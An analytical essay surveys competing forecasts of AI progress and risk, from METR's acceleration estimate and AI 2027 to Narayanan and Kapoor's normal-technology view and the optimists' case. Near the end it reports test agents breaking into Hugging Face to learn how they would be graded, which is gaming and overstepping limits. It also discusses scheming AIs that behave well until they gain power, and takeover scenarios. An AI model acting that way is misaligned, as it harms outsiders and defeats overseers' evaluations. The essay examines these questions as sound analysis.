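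According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4.

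Outsiders can't check the best evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. The data on unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the pace of progress changed only once, with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

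Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so algorithmic research must go perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. That research needs both labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

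speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments).

Making progress 2 to 3 times faster with the same chips therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much. If faster progress then speeds up further progress, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

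Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra's figure of 10, though the agreement may be a coincidence. METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report was poor evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

A more controlled test measured research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent did all the coding. Each had 40 hours on a single AI chip. The best human attempt set the standard for each of the eight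 tasks.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Efficiency by this measure has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A run with the model cost about a thirtieth as much as a run with a human expert.

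A second measure from the same experiment, which ignores computing time and compares only final scores, shows no acceleration. On this measure, the models' results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models reach a good result with much less experimenting, but their best results are improving at the same rate as before.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find rapid progress, based on METR's tests of public models. They add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

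### Chips, experiments and data

The best reason to doubt that a doubling will grow into a fiftyfold speed-up is that research can't go much faster than its slowest input. A company can run a million copies of an AI researcher, but they must all share the same chips for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, 100 times the labor with the same chips makes algorithmic progress only 10 times as fast. The gain is smaller if labor and chips are harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examines the same problem for coding. If a team spends half its time on code and can't speed up or reduce the other half, even instant, free code can only double its output. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the assumptions in the analysis.

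Data could also become a constraint. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that good judgment about research is harder to train because feedback takes longer and there are fewer examples. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, so their results may not carry over to experiments that take weeks on thousands of chips.

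They also set the problems themselves, so their results don't show whether AI can choose what to study. That skill is harder to measure because experts often disagree about which ideas are promising. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. The company estimates that human researchers agree with those answers 77% of the time. Such preferences are a less certain target for a model than a score that a computer can check.

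*AI 2027* already includes large bottlenecks. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only 4 times as fast. Progress later speeds up much more because the AIs get better at choosing experiments and so waste less computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues say about half of AI's growth since 2020 came from using existing computing power better. The Opus 5.5 result is the first good sign that AI can choose experiments well, and it came earlier than in the scenario, where Agent-2 has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist in January 2027.

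Even so, a high multiplier may not last. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that human researchers halve every year. If AI made research 100 times as fast, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it reached a limit. Faster research reaches any limits sooner, so the size of the explosion depends on how far away they are.

Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks as well. The public evidence is good enough to reject the claim that limited chips and data have kept AI from speeding up AI research at all. It can't show whether a doubling at one company will become a tenfold speed-up, and the case for fast progress depends on a speed-up of roughly that size.

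### Danger without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone whenever it came, so a long delay wouldn't reassure them. They think the outcome is easy to predict even though the date isn't, just as you can know that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

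Developers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody understands the result well enough to say what it will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which "trained" humans to seek out energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness itself, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI that behaves well in training could likewise end up pursuing something its makers never intended. They argue that if it were much more capable than humans, it would take the resources it needed and leave people without the means to live, even if it didn't hate them.

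Developers usually learn from failures, but they may not get the chance with a superintelligence, because they could not recover from the first serious mistake. Tests on a system too weak to escape don't establish how a stronger one will behave when it can.

The weakest part of the argument is the confidence of its conclusion. Developers can test, retrain and partly inspect their models, which evolution could not do with humans, so the comparison is better evidence that training *can* produce unintended goals than that it will produce fatal ones. But the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2090 could accept all of it, as long as they did not expect the methods and the understanding behind them to improve greatly by then.

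Kokotajlo's team puts more weight on pace than Yudkowsky and Soares do, and its proposed remedy reflects this. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the team published in 2026, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after what Rodriguez and Cox call "a cautious decade" of work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the research altogether, and set no date for resuming it.

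## The case that AI will change society slowly and manageably

Kokotajlo's team and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about how much speed matters, but both expect the decisive events to happen inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those events to happen outside the companies. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, and that developing a model changes little until then. On this view, even after a sudden leap in AI capability in a laboratory, the world would still have years to decide what the new system may do.

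Many readers take "normal" to mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect more change in the job market than most economists who study the subject do. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the word, arguing that machines able to take over large portions of human occupations would be highly abnormal.

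They also mean the phrase as advice. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis in the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that their forecast depends partly on people making the choices they recommend, whereas the *AI 2027* team tried only to predict and doesn't endorse the choices in its story. If governments let companies deploy AI recklessly and disaster followed, their advice might still have been right even though their forecast was wrong.

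Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that better models can't by themselves remove the obstacles to using them. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. They say the two arguments share only a few premises, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

### Four stages from a model to its effects

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan divided the path from invention to social change into four stages, each with its own speed limits, and used software engineering to illustrate the stages.

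| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| *Methods:* models gain capabilities | Language models learn to write code | Computing costs, a shortage of new ideas |
| *Products:* developers turn capabilities into tools | Coding agents | Unreliability, costly errors, knowledge nobody has written down |
| *Early adoption:* people learn to use the tools | Programmers move from casual experiments to disciplined use of agents | Habits, time spent learning |
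| *Adaptation:* organizations, laws and norms change | Perhaps firms write their own software instead of buying it | Regulation, the need for many people to change together |

The limits on how fast methods improve are the least convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and cited an analysis of more than a billion citations in which new ideas had more trouble catching on in fields that published more papers. But METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that any such crowding hasn't stopped progress from accelerating. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this limit, because it is meant to hold however fast methods improve.

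The product stage is slower because developers have to improve many products through real-world use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

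Tests can also miss faults that appear in use. Epic, a medical records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was drawing on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

That tool was much simpler than a modern language model, but Narayanan argues that unreliability still holds AI agents back. A score of 70% on a benchmark could mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of the tasks, or that it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A business could hand over work to the first agent but not to the second. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other kinds of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy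 rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that an agent can't yet be general-purpose, work without supervision and handle high-stakes tasks all at once.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan says it takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. Even before AI, coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, an engineer could produce at most 1.5 times as much. Larger gains would require reorganizing the work, as electricity required redesigning factories. Some organizations put off such changes for a very long time. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, though the problems caused by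 the delay are obvious.

The history of electricity is good evidence that people reorganize slowly around a new machine, but it is weaker evidence about how slowly they will reorganize around AI, which can help with the work. AI can already do some of the work of redesigning a factory or drafting a new training manual, which a dynamo couldn't do. Measuring how much this shortens the delay will require economic data.

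### Why self-improving AI would still meet outside limits

Recursive self-improvement is central to the fast-and-dangerous view, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their original essay. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that an AI can't overcome external limits by improving its own design. Developing a medical treatment, for example, often takes 10 to 15 years and trials with thousands of people. A self-improving AI might propose better drugs, but doctors would still have to test them on patients and wait for the results.

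In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan separates recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, which people tend to treat as one event. He argues that none implies any of the others. He thinks even existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as firms and regulators slowly removed the obstacles. If he is right, no country can win the economic benefits of AI by reaching a technical milestone first.

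A company that announced recursive self-improvement could mean very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests thousands of small changes to its design, and a program tests them and keeps the ones that work. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into improving AI. Narayanan expects AI to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. He said in July that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, though he described his explanations for this as hypotheses. AI has since helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which makes that gap look smaller, but the proofs fit his distinction because a computer can check them.

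In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They also wrote there that the field was nowhere close to achieving it. Near the beginning of the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past.

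This condition matters because Narayanan and Kapoor otherwise say that news about capabilities shouldn't change anyone's opinion of their view. If the outside limits would hold against any AI, self-improvement wouldn't make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so they must think that a sufficiently capable AI might get around some of those limits. What METR found at Anthropic falls well short of AI research without humans, but it is evidence about the development that Narayanan and Kapoor single out.

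### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, responded to the original essay by arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient today without telling anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of this informal use is mundane, such as turning dictation into notes, and that doctors who ask for a second opinion still make the decisions themselves.

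Alexander also thinks the *AI 2027* story requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. Once they had superintelligence, he argues, it could help them with the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

This is his best point, and the original essay leaves part of it unanswered. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. That limit is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but *AI 2027* is largely about a military rivalry. Evidence about hospitals and law firms is of little use in predicting what an army would do if it thought its enemy was months ahead.

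Alexander is less persuasive about learning from the real world. He attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to inefficient learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and he sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient than that. He may be right about driving, but much of a drug trial is spent waiting to see how patients respond, and learning more efficiently can't make them respond sooner.

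The two sides disagree less about AI self-improvement than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. Alexander agrees, but argues that continuous change could still be dangerously fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander's reply point by point. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it mostly talked past them, because he and they saw different cruxes. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. When the team then asked about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that detailed scenarios for such dates make sense only to people who already share the team's assumptions.

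They are right that a forecaster can reject a scenario without writing another one. But their answer on self-improvement repeats that the limits are external, while Alexander claims that a superintelligence could remove external limits by influencing the people who maintain them. Its ability to do that depends on what it can do that humans can't.

### Intelligence, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think "power" describes what is at stake better than "intelligence" does. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In these terms, the fear of superintelligence is that more capable AI will gain more power and humans will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that AI will gain more power as a result, because people decide which accounts, machines and decisions it has access to.

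Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on limiting AI's power, which they think needs no scientific breakthrough. They doubt that giving AI good goals is a dependable defense. People who fear superintelligence focus on goals because they doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable AI. The Ezra Klein Show titled its October 2026 interview with Narayanan *Intelligence Isn't Power*, after the distinction he and Kapoor draw between an AI's intelligence and its power.

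The same distinction changes how Narayanan and Kapoor compare humans with machines. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern people would be superintelligent to someone from the distant past. They see AI as one more tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI. Narayanan describes this as a race that humans can win if they choose not to let AI systems act alone.

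Alexander finds this evasive. He cites a partly joking paper that uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine could be larger than a human, since size could mean height, weight or volume. He writes that people can disagree about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but nobody doubts that Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, and AI could one day be that far ahead of us. He also sees no reason why the best human performance should be the best possible. Evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for accurate forecasting, and people keep breaking records as populations grow and methods improve.

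Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the point about the savanna is irrelevant because they never claimed that human biology sets the limit. They expect people to keep improving, partly by using AI.

Each side answers a claim that the other doesn't quite make. Tools clearly extend human ability, but this doesn't show that a person working with an AI will always add something to what the AI could do alone. In chess, a person can now hardly do better than accept the machine's move. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and attribute it to the fact that chess rewards enormous numbers of fast calculations. They think few important tasks are like that. The dispute therefore depends on how many tasks resemble chess, and Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could help settle it.

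### Testing the predictions on persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks because chance plays such a large part in the outcome.

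The choice of tasks matters for safety as well as for the theory, because an AI that could persuade its guards to release it, or predict a government's every move, would be much harder to control.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction, because no system could have nearly tripled the canvassers' results if they had been near the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

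The experiment doesn't refute the prediction. Donating costs money, but people often give to charity gladly, so a donor hasn't necessarily acted against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier experiment, in which AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus. A direct test would compare AI with skilled human manipulators at persuading people to do something they would clearly regret, such as revealing a password or moving their savings into a bad investment. For ethical reasons, researchers could only run a mild version. The canvassers would also need AI assistance for the result to count against the broader claim about people with tools.

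*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

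The small effect is reassuring about hidden political manipulation, at least of this kind. It doesn't confirm the prediction, because the experiment compared two ways of using AI rather than AI with trained humans. The experiment also measured opinions, and a person loses nothing by holding a different view on economic policy. The larger effect makes it hard to argue that AI is a weak persuader in general. The two experiments suggest that AI can already be more persuasive than professionals when someone knowingly talks with it for a while, but they leave open whether it can lead people to harm themselves.

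Forecasting results are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though they are older. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how accurately AI models and people predict future events. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model. It estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

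The prediction would fail if AI alone were clearly more accurate about geopolitics than a team of good forecasters with their usual tools. Catching up wouldn't refute it, because it allows AI to equal trained humans but not to do meaningfully better. A higher overall score on ForecastBench wouldn't be enough either, because the benchmark includes questions on subjects such as share prices and economic statistics as well as on conflicts and politics. If the team may also use the best AI, the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute, since the team could copy the AI's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to show that the humans improved on it.

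An AI that was only as good as the best forecasters would still change a great deal. There are few superforecasters, and they need time to think, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Even if the prediction is right about how well AI can forecast, the amount of forecasting AI can do could make its effects larger than the prediction might suggest.

### Resilience instead of prevention

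Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, which they define as one whose true size might be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements showed which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how the future will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

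Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the familiar story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world to do so. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it that much power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI could pretend to behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

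Alexander objects that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten, so the two kinds of risk differ only in degree. He recalls early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others thought the worst outcomes depended on too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof was the more harmful mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on misalignment, but they object to drastic restrictions that governments would justify with probabilities nobody can base on data or a tested model.

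They recommend resilience, which means improving society's capacity to deal with harm whatever its source. To counter AI-written phishing emails, they would strengthen spam filters, browsers and staff training rather than try to build a model that refuses to write persuasive emails. The model has no way to determine whether an email is meant for marketing or fraud, because the same text could be used for either. They also want governments to collect better information about how people use AI and how it fails, and to help defenders use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

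They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because it would concentrate power. They worry most about people and companies using AI for their own ends, which could deepen inequality or undermine democracy. But they acknowledge that making powerful AI widely available could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. Because their own assumptions could be wrong, they also ask governments to prefer policies that would do no harm in that case. Better cybersecurity easily meets that standard, but openly releasing the most powerful models doesn't, because nobody can take them back.

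Events in 2026 also cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks come mainly from deployment. Hundreds of OpenAI agents that were taking a test gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test would grade them. Other agents under evaluation attacked a software repository. OpenAI hadn't released these agents to customers, yet they harmed outsiders. One could answer that giving an agent tools and a possible route to the internet is already a form of deployment, but then the development stage is less of a safe period than the original essay implied.

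In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their most substantial work on safety since the original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

### LeCun's different route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also expects a slow and manageable transition, because he thinks current methods won't reach human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, say their argument holds even if AI capabilities advance rapidly.

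Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and LeCun argues that text contains too little about how the physical world works. A small child learns that unsupported objects fall long before learning to read. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a different kind of system that learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and picks the action that best meets its objectives. Researchers would still have to invent much of this, so LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive gradually and with plenty of warning.

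LeCun also proposes this design as a way to control AI. Part of the system would score every outcome it imagines, and engineers would fix its basic drives so that neither training nor the system itself could change them. Those drives could include rules against harming people. A language model has no component where engineers could install such a rule, because its behavior emerges from training as a whole.

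As of 2026, agents based on language models do long software tasks and a growing share of AI research, which counts against LeCun's first claim much more than against Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The safety claim depends on engineers choosing the right drives, not on dates. Choosing them is difficult because even a drive that nobody can alter may have unintended results. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, people invented artificial sweeteners without ever losing their inborn taste for sweetness.

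## People who expect fast progress and benefit, or slow progress and harm

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion gives people time to keep AI under control, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think a fast takeoff takes that time away. Both groups therefore think slower is safer, but many people who study or build AI reason differently. Some executives and investors want AI to advance as fast as possible because they expect it to make almost everyone richer and healthier. Some economists, linguists and cognitive scientists expect much less of AI and still think it does serious harm.

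Anyone who welcomes rapid change needs a view on whether people will stay in control of very capable AI and who will get the wealth it creates. The leading optimists have views on both questions, but those views contradict one another.

### Altman's gentle takeoff

Altman's dates are nearly as early as those in *AI 2027*. In June 2025, he wrote that takeoff had already started, that AI would probably find new insights in 2026, and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. Besides AI speeding up AI research, he describes two other feedback loops. The value AI creates pays for more data centers, and robots could one day mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots. Once machines build the data centers, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

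Altman calls this gentle because people adapt. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they never could before. He expects people to find new work because they care about other people and very little about machines. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, and he hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us.

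Adaptation is a good answer to changes that people can recover from, such as losing a job in a growing economy, but a poor one to losing control of AI, because people could gradually get used to that too. Altman seems to recognize the difference, since his plan puts solving alignment before spreading access. But he gives no reason to expect researchers to solve it before superintelligence arrives, and doesn't say what should happen if they don't. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

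### Who gets the wealth

Altman wants superintelligence to be so cheap and widespread that no person, company or country has too much of it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relies on markets. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he described markets and innovation as a machine that spirals upward. Fortune (2023) reported that he believes free markets lift people out of poverty. *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), Teddy Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, quotes Andreessen's claim that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Andreessen thinks AI may bring record growth in jobs and wages.

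The founders of the company Mechanize expect wages to collapse, and they welcome it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started the company to automate all work, by building simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practice. In their launch statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured the market by what the world's workers earn, around $60 trillion a year. (Erdil expects full automation to take longer than many people at AI companies do.)

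Barnett and colleagues argue in *Life after work* (2025) that people would still prosper if machines could do their jobs. Once a machine can do a job, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. Wages then fall as machines get cheaper, perhaps below what a person needs to live. But total output rises, because companies can add AI workers much faster than a human population can grow. People would live on investments, rent and government payments. They estimate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

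They compare this future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens there can retire at 50, with a pension of at least $5,700 a month.

Their evidence that governments would share the money is historical. As rich countries grew richer, they raised public social spending from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% now. Wealthy people had strong reasons to stop this increase but failed to do so. Much of the money goes to people who don't work, such as pensioners. This is the best support for the idea that governments will provide for people whose labor they don't need.

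But those governments still need everyone else's labor. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a "thin veneer" view, on which governments and owners of capital treat people well because they need workers. On this view, full automation would leave them no incentive to provide anything that cost them even a little. The research group Epoch AI discusses a similar worry about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Citizens might depend on the state's goodwill after their work had lost most of its value, so Epoch AI explores ways to give people tangible control over the machines, with a "kill switch" as an extreme illustration.

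We can't tell from history which explanation is right, because no large, rich country has ever been able to run without most of its people. Qatar comes closest, but it is an awkward model. Its citizens are rich, but an emir rules them, and their wealth comes mostly from natural gas. The arrangement also works only because the migrants who do the work can't take over the state, and an AI workforce would have to stay just as powerless.

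Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing might starve. They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, a group that excludes most of the world's population.

*The future of AI is already written* (2025) raises another difficulty by arguing that people can delay automation but not stop it. Inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminum. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces workers is similarly hard to refuse, because a country without it would fall far behind.

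In the reply *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger Keller complains that the essay argues at length that the result is inevitable but spends only a paragraph and a half on why it would be good. *Life after work* partly fills that gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, in which Barnett and colleagues wrote that a society's stage of development determines certain social structures as well as its technologies. If so, welfare states that developed in economies dependent on human labor may not survive once that labor is no longer needed.

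### Why fast optimists expect to stay in control

Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by building successive versions and correcting the faults. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reject Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers will get only one chance. They argue that there are many stages between an AI that can't resist anyone and one that could defeat everyone. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle of the same scale, since nobody could easily shut the company down, but it couldn't easily take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems at each stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

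This only works if the intermediate stages last long enough for people to learn from them. In *AI 2027*, AI passes through many such stages within months. So the argument that progress can be both fast and safe depends on progress being slow enough for testing to keep up with capabilities. Altman's reassuring description of takeoff as one smooth curve has the same weakness, because a smooth curve can still be very steep.

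Developers must also be able to see the faults. The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that faults are easier to see in AI than in people. Developers can look at every number in a model and adjust all of them toward the behavior they want, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can also run the same test thousands of times on a model that has no memory of the earlier runs. Each controllable generation of AI could then help control the next. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

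*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having the numbers is very different from understanding what they do, and that research into what happens inside models is slow.

A later essay by Belrose and Pope, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed a "counting argument" for expecting this. Under this argument, an AI that behaves well sincerely needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now helps it with nearly all of them. There are more possible schemers than sincere AIs, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

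Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to addition. A network that adds two whole numbers below 10,000 can receive 100 million different pairs, and there are 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained networks on only 992 pairs. The number of possible ways to answer every pair while getting those 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get nearly every other sum wrong. By the logic of counting, the networks should have learned one of them, but they gave good answers to sums they had never seen.

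This is a strong reply to the counting argument, because it shows that training doesn't choose at random among the solutions that fit the examples. It is weaker evidence that AI will have good goals. A new test reveals a network that can't add, but a scheming AI would pass the test just as a sincere one would, and would behave differently only once it had a real chance to act.

Estimates of this risk also determine how harmful a delay seems. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes Andreessen's claims that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. But if the extra year lowered the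 chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 8 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Andreessen's conclusion therefore follows only if delay does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

### Amodei expects both extremes

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is hard to place in a single cell of the table. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was about the dangers. The blogger madplay, in *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, points out that both essays concern the same level of AI, but the later one is about what happens if it arrives before society is ready.

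Amodei thought such AI could be two years away. According to Semafor, he considered disaster plausible but not inevitable, and feared that AI could seize power, that autocratic states could use it for repression, or that individuals could use it to make biological weapons. He rejected "doomerism", which he thought had often sounded like religion or science fiction. But he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, when such fears had been more fashionable (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

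In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In September he called for slowing frontier AI development, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

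The emphasis changed between the two essays, but they are consistent, because the hope and the fear come from the same abilities. An AI that could do a century of biology in a decade could also help someone design a pathogen. Someone who expects more from AI may therefore think that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are both more likely, and that anything in between is less likely. Many respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers likewise expected a good outcome without ruling out a terrible one.

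### How weak AI can do harm

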